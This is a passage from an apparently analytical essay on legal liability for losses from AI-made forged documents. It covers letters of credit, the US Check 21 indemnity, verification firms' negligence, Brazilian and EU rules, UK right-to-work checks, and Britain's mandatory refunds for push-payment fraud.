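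The usual defence of this arrangement is that the importer chose the exporter and can choose which documents to demand, such as a certificate from a named inspection company that has seen the coffee being loaded. But if the letter of credit asks only for an "independent" inspector, UCP 600 allows anyone except the exporter to issue the certificate, even a friend of the exporter. The bank charges a fee for checking documents and would have to charge much more if it also insured the cargo.

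National law limits the safe harbour. Under New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014), a bank that learns of a forgery must still pay certain innocent parties, such as another bank that has already paid out in good faith. In other cases it may pay or refuse, as long as it acts in good faith. A court can block payment if the importer is more likely than not to prove the forgery and those who might lose by the delay are adequately protected. Under Trans-Lex's *U.C.C* (1995), a bank that pays against a forged signature of the exporter has also not discharged its promise, so the real exporter can still demand payment.

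The ICC decision shows how strictly the safe harbour applies between banks. A bank had accepted six sets of documents under two letters of credit, then refused to pay, alleging fraud in the bills of lading. The ICC's experts held that it had to pay unless local law prevented it, because fraud was for a court to decide. They held this even though the bank claiming payment had not yet advanced any of its own money. New York's rule might have allowed a refusal in that case, because it protects an intermediary bank that has given value.

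Under this rule, banks judge documents by appearance, so they can detect only the bad ones that look bad. If generative AI lets forgers produce complete, consistent sets of papers, the banks' checks will catch fewer forgeries, but the banks' liability will stay the same. Importers would then have to protect themselves by paying for inspections or by asking carriers to confirm each shipment directly.

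### Paying for lost security features

The closest thing in older law to a charge for weakening documents is the Check 21 Act, an American statute of 2003. It allows a bank to scan a paper cheque and send on a printed copy, called a substitute check. Under the U.S. Code, an accurate copy with the right wording is the legal equivalent of the original, and a bank can pass it on without the recipient's agreement. But the copy loses evidence found in the original, such as the watermark, the special paper and the pressure of the pen.

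Under the Act's indemnity, the bank that creates the copy and each bank that later passes it on for payment must compensate recipients for losses caused by receiving the copy instead of the original. The official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) gives two examples. In one, an account holder cannot prove that a signature is forged because only the original would show the pen pressure. In the other, a bank pays a copy of a fraudulent cashier's cheque when its usual checks of the original would have caught the fraud. An expert witness's article on JurisPro gives a fuller version of the second example, in which the bank would have inspected the original for security features because of the cheque's amount.

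Several conditions keep the indemnity narrow:

- The claimant must show that the original would have prevented the loss.
- If the copy was accurate and nobody sought payment twice, the claimant recovers at most the amount of the cheque, plus interest and expenses.
- The claimant's own carelessness reduces the payment in proportion.
- The indemnifying bank can limit its liability by producing the original or a good enough copy.

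A bank that pays can also try to recover the money from the bank that sent it the copy, and so on back to the bank that made it, or from the forger. The cost therefore tends to fall on the bank that made the copy, since copying removed the security features. That bank saves the expense of transporting paper, so it can weigh the saving against the extra fraud.

As a precedent for AI-era forgery, the rule fits some parties far better than others. Suppose a website charges a fee to collect documents from applicants and pass them to lenders. Suppose also that banks digitally sign their statements, but the website converts every upload to a plain image, which destroys the signatures. A lender that received the original file would have seen that a forged statement had no valid signature, but after conversion, genuine and forged statements both look unsigned. This is very close to the fraudulent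 cashier's cheque, and the cause of the loss would be easier to prove than with pen pressure, because a digital signature either verifies or does not. If a lender lost £5,000 and a court found it 40% to blame for ignoring other warnings, the website would owe £3,000.

The case is weaker if the lender itself asks for photographs of documents. Check 21 protects recipients who have to accept copies, but this lender chose them. Because the lender removed the security features, an indemnity would leave the loss with it. A bank that replaces paper statements with unsigned files is harder to classify. It saves money and makes forgery easier, but it doesn't pass any particular statement to a lender or receive payment for doing so. One could still argue that it should pay for the saving, but that would be a new duty, not an application of this one.

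The Check 21 indemnity fits model developers worst of all. A model that generates a bank statement has not removed anything from an existing document, and the lender would not otherwise have received a safer original. An AI tool that erases a watermark from a genuine file is a closer match, but the indemnity binds those who pass the document along the chain, not the toolmaker. Check 21 is thus a good precedent for charging intermediaries that discard provenance marks, the watermarks or signed data that show where a file came from, but it offers little support for charging the makers of forgery tools.

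The indemnity does not protect someone who handled only an electronic image that never passed through a printed substitute check. This left a gap as banks moved from paper copies to images, and regulators have had to add separate promises for electronic cheques. The U.S. Treasury (2004) avoided the gap for government cheques by applying a similar indemnity to electronic images from the start. A rule for documents would therefore need to cover the loss of security features in general, rather than one kind of copy.

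### The person deceived and the person impersonated

A forged document can harm both the party that relied on it and the person whose name the forger used, and their claims are quite different. The relying party, such as a lender or landlord, chose to act on the document and expected to profit. It could have asked for better proof or charged more for the risk. The named person did not choose to take part in the transaction.

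Cheque law protects the impersonated person well. A forged signature does not bind them, and the bank must restore their money if they report the forgery in time. In the Vermont case, the lieutenant whose name Howard forged lost nothing, and the dispute was between the Treasury and a bank. Likewise, a person who did not sign a loan agreement, or authorise anyone to sign it, does not owe the money.

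In practice, people whose identities are used in a fraudulent application may have to prove that they did not authorise it. A lender that believes its documents are genuine will pursue the person named on them and report the missed payments. Mr H's dispute with NatWest shows how leaving the loss where it falls can put a cost on someone who says he never authorised the application. A false payslip can also make its victim look like the forger, because it carries their name and supports an application that appears to benefit them.

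Under American law, credit bureaus must block entries resulting from identity theft within four business days of receiving the victim's official report of the theft and proof of identity. This corrects the record but does not compensate victims for lost time, refused loans or higher interest rates. Victims have also had trouble recovering these losses from lenders. In 2003 the Supreme Court of South Carolina refused to let a man sue Citibank and other card issuers for negligence after they gave cards to an impostor using his name. The issuers could have checked the applications and he could not, but the court held that they owed him no duty of care because he was not their customer.

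The result is poor even by the standards of the cost-reducing approach. The lender has a reason to prevent the fraud because it loses the money it lent, but it ignores the harm to the person impersonated. If an impostor's £2,000 loan also costs that person £1,000 in time and lost credit, the lender will spend on prevention as if the fraud did £2,000 of damage instead of £3,000. Making the lender pay the other £1,000 would correct this without making the impersonated person careless, because they can do little to stop strangers inventing documents in their name.

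### Whether the victim's care still helps

The main argument for leaving losses with relying parties is moral hazard. Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?*, a consumer-law blog post about an American instant-payment service, notes that consumers can avoid being cheated by being extremely careful. If a bank always paid, consumers would have less reason to pause before sending money to a stranger. Most of the evidence on whether refunds have this effect comes from Britain's refund scheme.

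The usual reply, that care cannot help when the fake is invisible, is right about one kind of care, close reading of the document. Take the landlord from the earlier insurance example, who loses an average of £50 per payslip to forgery if he does not check. Suppose that reading each payslip closely takes £5 worth of time and used to catch 60% of forgeries, saving £30. If better fakes cut the share caught to 5%, the same reading saves only £2.50, so a sensible landlord stops doing it even though he bears the whole loss.

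But the £10 check with the employer is as worthwhile as before, because it does not depend on how the payslip looks. Better fakes therefore weaken the moral hazard argument for examining documents more closely, but may strengthen the argument for checking with the source.

The reply is stronger when the victim has no usable source to check. The employer may not answer, or may refuse to discuss its staff, and a phone number printed on the payslip may belong to the forger. Someone who receives a convincing invoice with their builder's logo and changed bank details can call a number they already had, but only if they think to. Large lenders can set up such checks once and use them thousands of times, while a household that buys one house or hires one builder in ten years has to learn what to check for the sake of a single transaction.

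Leaving the loss with the landlord also encourages wrongful refusals, since he can avoid forged payslips by rejecting applicants whose employers are hard to reach. The moral hazard argument covers only the fraud he prevents, not these refusals.

So the argument supports leaving a substantial loss with businesses that can contact the issuer directly. It is weaker for people who can't, and it doesn't support leaving the loss with those whose names the forger used.

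### What private insurance covers

A victim who bears the loss can try to insure against it. The official comment on section 3-405 assumes that employers will do so by buying fidelity bonds, which cover theft and fraud by employees. Such bonds are more useful when a clerk diverts a large cheque than when an employee fakes a $100 receipt.

Insurance covers fraud by outsiders less well. Businesses buy commercial crime policies, but the forgery section typically covers cheques and similar orders or promises to pay, not the documents that persuade someone to make a payment. A landlord who lets a flat relying on a forged payslip loses rent, which such a policy does not normally insure. Banks buy a broader bond. The standard American form covers lending against certain forged papers, including deeds and share certificates, but only if the bank had the original in its physical possession. Payslips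 and bank statements are not normally on the list. Insurers, like the drafters of Check 21, relied on the physical document, and an emailed file has no paper original to possess.

Deception raises a further difficulty because the victim sends the money willingly. In 2016 a US federal appeals court ruled on a fraud against Apache, an oil company. A caller claiming to represent one of Apache's suppliers asked it to change the supplier's bank details, and Apache asked for the request on the supplier's letterhead. The fraudsters emailed a forged letter. An employee called the number printed on it, was told the request was genuine and made the change. Apache lost about $2.4 million. The court held that Apache's insurance against computer fraud did not cover the loss, because the email was only incidental to the payments. In 2018 another appeals court reached the opposite result for Medidata, a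 software company that lost $4.8 million after receiving emails faked to look like they came from its president.

Insurers responded by selling separate cover for deception, often called social engineering cover, within crime or cyber policies. This cover usually has a sub-limit, a lower maximum payout than the rest of the policy. Sub-limits of $100,000 to $250,000 are common in policies with overall limits of $1 million or more. A company that loses $800,000 to a forged invoice might recover only $250,000, minus the excess (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays). Many policies also pay only if the policyholder confirmed the request using contact details it already had. This condition preserves the policyholder's incentive to check with the source. Apache would not have met it, because it called the number on the letterhead.

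Cyber insurance adds only limited cover for forged documents. Its core cover is for intrusions into computer systems, stolen data and the resulting interruption. An applicant who uploads a forged payslip hasn't broken into anything, so cover depends on the policy's wording on deception and the sub-limit that applies. Some cyber insurers have tried to reassure customers. In 2024, for example, the American provider Coalition added wording to confirm that its funds-transfer cover includes instructions faked with AI.

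The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a different kind of policy, liability insurance, which pays when other people sue the policyholder. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. These will matter little for forged documents, because general liability policies mainly cover physical injury, property damage and a short list of other wrongs such as defamation. A lender deceived by a forged statement suffers pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage.

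The broader exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted in 2025 could matter much more. It is meant for policies such as professional liability cover, which does pay for purely financial harm, and it applies both to the policyholder's own use of AI and to a failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI. A business that checks documents for lenders would lose its cover for the mistake its customers are most likely to sue over. If the business were small, a lender could win the case and still collect very little.

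## Making the firms that check documents pay

Lenders, landlords and employers often pay someone else to check documents. Making the checker pay when it misses a forgery seems natural, since it offered the expertise and took a fee. English, Brazilian and European law all do this to some extent. Liability gives checkers a reason to catch more fakes, but seldom an equal reason to believe honest people.

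### The chain behind a check

A lender may pay a verification firm to check an applicant's bank statement or identity. That firm may buy software that checks for signs of editing, pay another company to compare the applicant's face with her passport photo, and send doubtful files to freelance reviewers. The lender has a contract only with the verification firm, and the applicant may never learn who judged her statement.

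Contracts for document checking usually cap what the checker owes, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a firm charges £2 per application to check the 10,000 applications in the earlier loan example, 100 of which contain a forgery that would each cost the lender £5,000. If the firm's liability is capped at its £20,000 in fees, it reaches the cap after missing four forgeries. If it misses 30, the lender loses £150,000 and recovers £20,000. After the fourth miss, the firm's only reason to do better is the fear of losing customers.

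The cap may be fair to the lender. Covering 30 missed forgeries in full would cost the firm £15 per application, so it would have to raise the price of its check from £2 to at least £17. A lender with thousands of loans may prefer the cheaper check and keep the risk, but a landlord with one flat may not, and the applicant has no say in the contract.

### Liability for careless statements

Someone who has no contract with the checker must rely on negligence law. English courts rarely award damages for pure economic loss, and the main exception began with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank, Heller & Partners, gave a favourable reference. The client then failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people who take responsibility for information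 can owe damages for giving it carelessly, even without a contract. But Heller had given its reference "without responsibility", so it owed nothing.

A lender that asks a bank whether a statement is genuine is in much the same position as the agency. The bank earns nothing by answering, so it will probably disclaim responsibility or refuse. Liability for mistakes could make the bank even less willing to answer and deprive lenders of their most reliable check.

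Courts do not always accept disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the buyer of a modest house in Norwich paid £36.89 for a survey commissioned by a building society. The surveyor missed a defect, and bricks from the chimney later fell through the roof. The Lords held that he owed the buyer a duty of care, because he knew she would probably rely on his valuation, and that his disclaimer was unreasonable. But in 2017 the Irish Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the buyer of a commercial property bore the risk of an error in the estate agents' brochure, because the agents had not clearly taken responsibility for its accuracy.

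These cases suggest that a large lender would struggle to escape a cap it had agreed to. A landlord has a better claim if they let a flat after reading a report the tenant bought from a verification firm, especially if the firm knew that landlords read its reports.

An applicant whose genuine statement the firm labels as fake has a weaker claim. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords allowed a man to sue over a careless reference that had damaged his job prospects, but he had worked for the business that gave it. A verification firm usually has no such relationship with an applicant, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover the applicant.

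### Whether missing a fake is careless

A checker can make a mistake without being negligent. English courts usually ask whether a responsible body of people in the same profession would have done the same, so negligence depends on what competent checkers can detect. Tests published in 2026 suggest that they can detect little just by looking.

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI agents to change names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, leaving amounts, dates and balances unchanged. The agents produced 134 forged files, and three people with loan-processing experience each reviewed one applicant's set without knowing that anything was false. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) raised a concern caused by the editing.

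All 14 valid concerns were about numbers that did not match, and nobody identified a fake by its appearance. The reviewers noticed the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it was within a single document, and in 5 of the 78 where it was only between documents. They raised no valid concern about the 31 files without a mismatch. The study is small, its authors work for a company that sells forgery detection, and the reviewers earned $25 or $30 each.

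A test at the Université de Montréal had no such commercial interest. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public 20 images each, of the kind people submit in consumer disputes. Half were AI-made, and participants knew that some might be. They were right 64.8% of the time, not counting answers of "unsure". They missed 29.1% of the AI-made receipts and lists and called 51.3% of the genuine ones fake. The slowest fifth of answers were the least accurate, perhaps because people took longest over the hardest images.

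Four general-purpose AI models made the opposite mistake. They never called a genuine image fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of fakes from the hardest-to-detect generator. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Specialised software also makes many mistakes. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six detectors on photographs of documents such as receipts and tickets, and set each detector to pass 95% of the genuine ones. The best caught about 59% of the AI-made versions, compared with 73% for ordinary photographs. If 30 of 30,000 documents were fake, that detector would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 1,500 genuine documents.

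Identity documents may be harder to forge convincingly. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026), Vinogradov found that image models could copy the look of these documents but not their structural and forensic features. This helps only checkers who examine those features, which an uploaded photograph may not show. Good test results also don't guarantee good results in practice, and *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, examines this "Reality Gap".

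This evidence makes it hard to blame a checker for believing a statement that looked real, but easier to blame one that relied on visual inspection alone. Software can compare the account numbers within a statement at almost no cost, and the experienced reviewers missed most of those mismatches. Under Judge Hand's formula, a firm that skipped this comparison would be careless. Contacting the issuer would catch far more, but a £2 fee does not cover a £10 enquiry, so a court would also have to consider what service the lender had bought.

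Forgers can also adapt. Ren and colleagues note that using one consistent replacement for each number would remove every clue their reviewers found. A firm could then take reasonable care and still miss most fakes, and under a negligence rule the relying party would bear those losses.

### The law firms that paid an impostor

Firms that check documents have sometimes had to pay even when they were not careless. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), a fraudster posed as the owner of an empty London house and sold it to Dreamvar, a property developer, for £1.1 million. The sale went through very quickly at his insistence, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Property fraud stop press*. Neither Dreamvar's law firm, Mishcon de Reya, nor the seller's, Mary Monson Solicitors, ever met him. He took his fake identity documents to a third law firm to certify for Mary Monson, according to New Law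 Journal's *Fake house sale alert*.

Mishcon sent the £1.1 million to Mary Monson, which passed it on. The Land Registry spotted the fraud before it registered the purchase, but the money had already disappeared. Dreamvar sued both firms. As the law firm Kingsley Napley (2018) explains, Dreamvar argued that Mishcon should have warned it about identity fraud and obtained a binding promise that Mary Monson had taken reasonable steps to identify the seller.

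The High Court held that Mishcon had not been negligent. But Mishcon held the purchase money on trust and could release it only for a genuine sale, so paying it to an impostor was a breach of trust. English courts can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Dreamvar and P&P*, the judge accepted that Mishcon had done so, but refused to excuse the firm because it was insured and could absorb the loss better than its client.

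In May 2018 the Court of Appeal left Mishcon liable and held Mary Monson liable as well. Lord Justice Patten, quoted in Mondaq's *Solicitors as guarantors for conveyancing transactions*, reasoned that the transfer was a forgery, so no genuine sale had taken place and Mary Monson had no authority to release the money. Mary Monson therefore owed the full price. Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2018) notes that both firms were in breach of trust whether or not they had been negligent. According to Radcliffe Chambers' *Dreamvar*, the decision also gave Mishcon recourse against Mary Monson, which had failed to verify its client properly.

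The ruling protected the buyer and let the firm that had not been careless seek its money back from the one that had failed to check. It also led lawyers to try to pass the risk to each other. Landmark Chambers' *Who Do You Think You Are Kidding?* (2018) describes buyers' solicitors demanding formal warranties of clients' identities from sellers' solicitors.

Few document checkers are in the same position, because the ruling depended on the firms' control of the buyer's money. A verification firm that approves a payslip, for example, holds no money for anyone. Blaker and de Beneducci (2018) note that sellers' solicitors kept their usual protection from negligence claims by buyers. In a case the court heard alongside *Dreamvar*, estate agents were also not liable to the buyer in negligence, even where they had made no identity checks.

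### Brazilian banks and false accounts

Brazil places the loss on banks, which both check documents and rely on them when they open accounts. Under Súmula 479, a summary of case law that the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) adopted in 2012, banks are strictly liable for damage from third-party fraud in banking operations if the fraud is an "internal" risk, meaning one that belongs to the business of banking. In the 2011 ruling behind it, the court gave accounts and loans obtained with false documents as examples. Someone whose name a forger used to open an account can therefore claim from the bank without proving that it was careless, a right that the man who sued Citibank in South Carolina did not have.

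The bank still has a defence. In *REsp 2222137* (2025), which concerned accounts that fraudsters opened and kept for illegal activity, the STJ held that a bank must prove its service was not defective. In *REsp 2229519* (2025), the STJ considered whether banks must have systems that recognise and block unusual transactions, and found the bank's service defective. Brazilian courts can also reject a claim if the customer alone was at fault, for example by giving confidential details to a fraudster.

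If a forger defeats a bank's good technology, the bank's liability depends on what counts as a defect. Varela and Rocha (2026), in *Fraudes na abertura de contas digitais e assinatura biométrica facial*, examine whether a bank can escape liability just by producing a facial-recognition signature, or whether a false account opened that way is part of the ordinary risk of mass banking. Under the second view, the bank would pay even when it could not reasonably have detected the fake. It could then try to recover the money from the firm that ran the face check, but the liability cap in their contract would limit the amount.

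### Presuming that the provider was careless

European Union law offers a compromise between negligence and strict liability for some kinds of checker. The eIDAS regulation covers trust services, such as issuing the certificates behind electronic signatures. Under Article 13, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* (2024), a provider must pay for damage it causes by intentionally or negligently breaking the regulation's requirements. The victim normally has to prove the intention or negligence. But if the provider is "qualified", meaning a public supervisor has approved and officially listed it, the law presumes fault unless the provider disproves it. The original version of Article 13, in *Trust Services*, already included this presumption, and a 2024 amendment added an explicit right to seek compensation, including for non-financial harm.

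Suppose an impostor obtains a certificate in a company director's name and uses it to sign a loan agreement. The lender cannot see how the provider checked the impostor's identity, but under the presumption the provider has to explain it. Article 24, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, allows the provider to verify identities through a third party, but the provider keeps the duty to verify them. It must also have enough money or insurance to meet its liabilities, and pay for an audit at least every two years. These rules reduce the risk that a victim wins a case against a provider that cannot pay.

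The rule is narrow. A company that only gives a lender its opinion on uploaded payslips is not providing a trust service. A provider that met every requirement and was still deceived owes nothing. Providers may also limit the use of their certificates, for example to transactions below a certain value, and are not liable for losses beyond those limits if they announced the limits in advance and others could see them.

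### Protecting employers who make the prescribed checks

Britain's right-to-work rules give a safe harbour to employers, who rely on the documents, instead of charging the firms that check them. Employers face fines of up to £60,000 for each illegal worker, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Right to Work* (2026). They avoid the fine if they have made the checks the government prescribes, under a code whose latest version took effect on 1 October 2026, as Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) reports.

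Under the Home Office's *DRAFT: Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2026), an employer who checks a false document in the prescribed way is liable only if its falsity was "reasonably apparent", meaning that an untrained person could reasonably be expected to notice it in a careful but brief inspection without special equipment. Employers are therefore less likely to be liable for accepting a good forgery than a poor one, as are banks that pay under letters of credit.

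The Home Office has avoided much of this problem by prescribing checks that do not depend on how a document looks. For a worker with an eVisa, an online immigration record, the employer must enter a code into a government website and see the record directly. Employers cannot rely on scans or screenshots of most other documents. One exception is proof of a National Insurance number, which a worker may now show as a screenshot. That seems an obvious target for AI-made fakes, although the worker must also supply another approved document.

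An employer can also use a registered digital verification firm, but the employer still pays the fine if the check does not meet the requirements. Since October 2026, liability can extend along a chain of contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules Part 2* (2026) lists contract terms that a main contractor can use to protect itself. These terms require the supplier to check its workers, get consent before subcontracting, impose equivalent duties on subcontractors and allow audits.

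The safe harbour helps honest workers. An employer who has made the checks will not be fined for accepting an undetectable fake, and so gains nothing by rejecting someone over a vague suspicion. Lenders have no such protection.

### When refusing is cheaper than accepting

Suppose a lender earns m from lending to an honest applicant. A forged application causes a loss of L, and the lender bears a share s of it. If the chance of forgery is p, lending brings an expected profit of (1 − p)m − psL, while refusing brings nothing. The lender therefore refuses when

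p > m / (m + sL)

If m is £200, L is £5,000 and the lender bears the whole loss, it refuses anyone with more than a 3.8% chance of being a forger. If a verification firm refunds half the loss, the threshold rises to 7.4%. But if a loan is also worth £800 to an honest applicant, lending to her creates a total benefit of £1,000, and refusing an applicant makes sense for society only when the chance of forgery exceeds 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%.

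If ten applicants each have a 10% chance of being a forger, nine of them are honest on average. Lending to all ten would earn the lender £1,800 and cost it £5,000, so it turns them all away. The honest applicants lose £7,200 between them, and society gives up a net gain of £4,000.

A verification firm that has to cover the loss has an even stronger reason to be suspicious, because it earns the same fee whether it approves a file or flags it. Only the risk of annoying its customer discourages it from flagging. If a wrong flag costs the firm £5 in lost business and a missed forgery costs it £5,000, it will flag any file with more than a 0.1% chance of being forged. Ignoring insurance, a law firm that earns £2,000 from a £1.1 million purchase, and must repay the price if the seller is an impostor, would do better to turn down the work if the chance of an impostor exceeds about one in 550. Charging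 checkers only for the fakes they accept therefore makes them refuse too many honest people.

Reducing the lender's share of the loss would not solve the problem. If it bore only a fifth of the loss, its threshold would match society's, but it would stop making the £8 checks in the earlier example. Those checks saved it £35 per application when it bore the whole loss, but would now save it only £7, less than they cost.

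Charging the lender for its wrongful refusals as well would work better. If it paid c for each honest applicant it refused, it would refuse when

p > (m + c) / (m + c + sL)

If c is £800 and the lender bears the full loss from forgeries, the threshold is again 16.7%. The lender still has the full incentive to check, and it now takes into account the harm to the people it turns away.

### Second proofs, reasons and compensation

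Lenders can often ask for more proof instead of accepting or refusing immediately. If a £10 enquiry to the issuer always gave the right answer, enquiring would be more profitable than refusing as long as the chance of forgery was below 95%.

Applicants whose issuer does not answer need another form of proof, and the right-to-work rules are an example of how to allow one. An employer must offer a manual check to anyone who has no valid passport or does not want a digital check, and another way to prove identity if facial recognition fails. If a worker cannot show the usual documents, the employer can sometimes ask a Home Office checking service, which aims to reply within five working days. The Home Office also helps long-term residents who arrived before 1988 and may lack papers. A similar rule could require lenders to accept other reliable proof, such as direct confirmation from an employer,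 before refusing someone for suspected forgery.

A duty to give reasons would help applicants correct simple mistakes. Reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study called one file suspicious because of a large transfer from a savings product, another because a brokerage account was empty, and a third because tax amounts seemed to lack digits. All these features were in the genuine originals, so an honest applicant could probably have explained them in minutes. American law already entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, but "unable to verify income" can be enough, even though it doesn't identify the document the lender doubted.

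The main objection to giving reasons is that they also help forgers. Someone who learns that two account numbers did not match will correct them next time. A lender could reduce this risk by naming the document it doubts and asking the applicant to have the issuer confirm it, without explaining why. An honest applicant can do this, but a forger usually cannot.

Compensation comes closest to the charge c, but is harder to administer. Employment tribunals can award unlimited compensation to people who suffer discrimination in right-to-work checks, for example because an employer demanded documents only from workers with foreign surnames. This remedy does not help someone whose genuine passport merely looked odd. Lenders could also easily evade a general right to compensation for refused loans by giving a different reason for refusing, or by no longer advertising to people whose documents are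 hard to check.

A narrower rule seems more workable. Anyone who reports a document as false, whether to a customer or to a shared fraud database, would pay a fixed sum if the issuer later confirmed that it was genuine. A payment of £800 would raise the verification firm's threshold in the example above from 0.1% to about 14%. Few forgers could abuse the rule, because the issuer would have to confirm a document it never produced. But honest applicants would also need the issuer's confirmation, so the rule would work only if banks and employers had to respond to requests for it.

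## Mandatory refunds for payment fraud in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, British payment providers (banks and other firms that send or receive payments for customers) have had to refund most individuals who fall for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the victim is deceived into sending the money. For example, a family might receive an emailed invoice with its builder's logo on it and send £20,000 to the account printed at the bottom, which belongs to a forger. The refund rule is the main source of evidence on what happens when the law moves a fraud loss from the person deceived to the firms that handled the money.

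Britain first tried voluntary refunds. From May 2019, payment providers could sign a code that committed them to refunding victims, with exceptions such as customers who had ignored warnings. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other providers refunded only 17%. The 17% figure excludes TSB, a bank that never signed but ran its own refund guarantee. Whether victims got their money back therefore depended largely on where they banked. In 2023 Parliament told the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment systems, to make refunds compulsory.

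### From the claim to the refund

The victim claims from the provider that sent the money and normally has 13 months to do so. Under the legal definition, which Frontier Economics reproduces, a fraudster must have deceived or manipulated a consumer into sending money to an account that the consumer does not control. The money must also have gone to somebody the consumer did not mean to pay, or for a purpose the consumer did not intend. The forged builder's invoice meets this test, and so does a deposit on a flat that the supposed landlord does not own.

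The sending provider decides whether the claim qualifies and, if it does, has five business days to refund the customer. It can pause this deadline while it waits for information. In the rule's first 18 months, providers closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The sending provider then recovers half of the refund from the provider that received the money.

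A provider may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim and need not refund more than £85,000. If a victim loses £100,000, then, ignoring the excess, the sending provider refunds £85,000 and collects half of that from the receiving provider, so each provider bears £42,500 and the victim bears £15,000. More than 99% of reimbursable claims are below the £85,000 cap, and some providers choose to refund more than they must.

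The excess affects many more people. Someone who loses £300 may get back £200, and someone who loses £80 may get nothing. Providers that never signed the old code deducted an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for those that had signed it.

Customers must also meet a standard of caution, which requires them to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the provider's questions and agree to a police report if the provider asks. A provider can refuse a refund only if the customer's failure amounts to gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A slightly careless customer therefore loses no more than the excess, but a grossly negligent one can lose the whole payment. American cheque law instead splits a loss according to how much each side's carelessness contributed.

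The standard of caution and the excess do not apply to customers whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. Customers count as vulnerable if their circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Providers interpret this definition very differently, and the share of claimants they classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%.

The equal split does not depend on which provider could have stopped the fraud more cheaply. The sending provider can see that a customer is making an unusual payment, while the receiving provider can see that a new account takes in large sums and empties within the hour. Working out their shares case by case would be more precise but often not worth the expense. UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026 imply that the average loss in a purchase scam, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, was about £690.

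### Payments the rule leaves out

The rule covers transfers between British accounts through Faster Payments, the system that carries most near-instant bank transfers. The Bank of England applies similar rules to CHAPS, which handles very large payments. The main exclusions are:

- payments to accounts abroad
- payments to cryptocurrency exchanges
- payments between two accounts that the customer controls
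- payments by larger organisations
- civil disputes, such as a real builder doing bad work
- payments for unlawful purposes

The scheme excludes payments between a customer's own accounts, but it can still cover fraud that passes through them. If a fraudster persuades a customer to move savings to the customer's own account at another bank, and then on to the fraudster, the last payment can qualify for a refund. It usually doesn't if the money leaves through a cryptocurrency exchange. The consumer group Which? (2026) points out that the compulsory scheme also excludes transfers between customers of the same bank.

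The limit on size matters most for forged documents. The rule covers individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million, and charities with an annual income below £1 million. A company with 40 staff that pays a forged supplier's invoice has no claim, and neither does a lender that pays out a loan based on a fake payslip. A landlord who accepts a fake payslip has no claim either, because he loses rent but has sent the forger nothing. A shop with six staff that reimburses an employee's fake dinner receipt might satisfy the wording of the definition, since the payment was not for the purpose the shop intended, but the excess could cancel the whole refund on an £80 dinner.

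### Fraud in the first year

Frontier Economics evaluated the rule for the regulator between September 2025 and June 2026. It collected monthly data from 23 providers, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments, and held 25 interviews with providers, consumer groups, technology firms and others. The evaluation compared the rule's first year, which ended in September 2025, with April to December 2023. It treated the nine months before the rule as a transition, because providers already knew the final terms and some had begun to prepare.

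Victims often take months to realise that they have been cheated, so the most recent scams are always undercounted. To make the periods comparable, Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened and counted losses only if the victim reported them within six months. Those losses made up 80% of the reported value in 2023.

On this measure, losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule began. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116, so the drop was not due to people sending less money. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, although it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025 as small purchase and advance-fee scams became more common.

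The rule applied to every provider at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics therefore relies partly on differences between providers. Receiving providers had generally paid nothing before, so those whose accounts took in the most fraud faced the largest new costs. The five providers with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by 23% at most, and some did not reduce them at all.

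That is what one would expect if the threat of paying refunds made firms act, but there are other explanations. Providers with unusually high fraud in one period would tend to move back towards the average in the next under any law. Some also had only basic controls and were catching up. October 2024 also brought in a law that lets providers hold suspicious payments for longer and an extension of Confirmation of Payee, which tells payers whether the name they typed matches the account. Frontier Economics thinks the extension made little difference, because the largest banks had offered the service since 2020.

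The interviews are further evidence that the rule had an effect. One provider that had never signed the old code said the prospect of having to pay refunds led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. It bought new detection models, began holding risky payments and had losses about 50% below its forecast. Providers had warned against the rule before it began, so they had little reason to exaggerate its benefits. The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, particularly at firms with poor records, but the 21% also includes the effects of anything else that changed between 2023 and 2025.

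### Benefits and costs

Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all APP losses. Providers paid out about the same total as before because losses fell. Customers were therefore better off by the full £73m. They avoided £34m of losses that nobody would have refunded under the old arrangements and received £39m more through higher refund rates.

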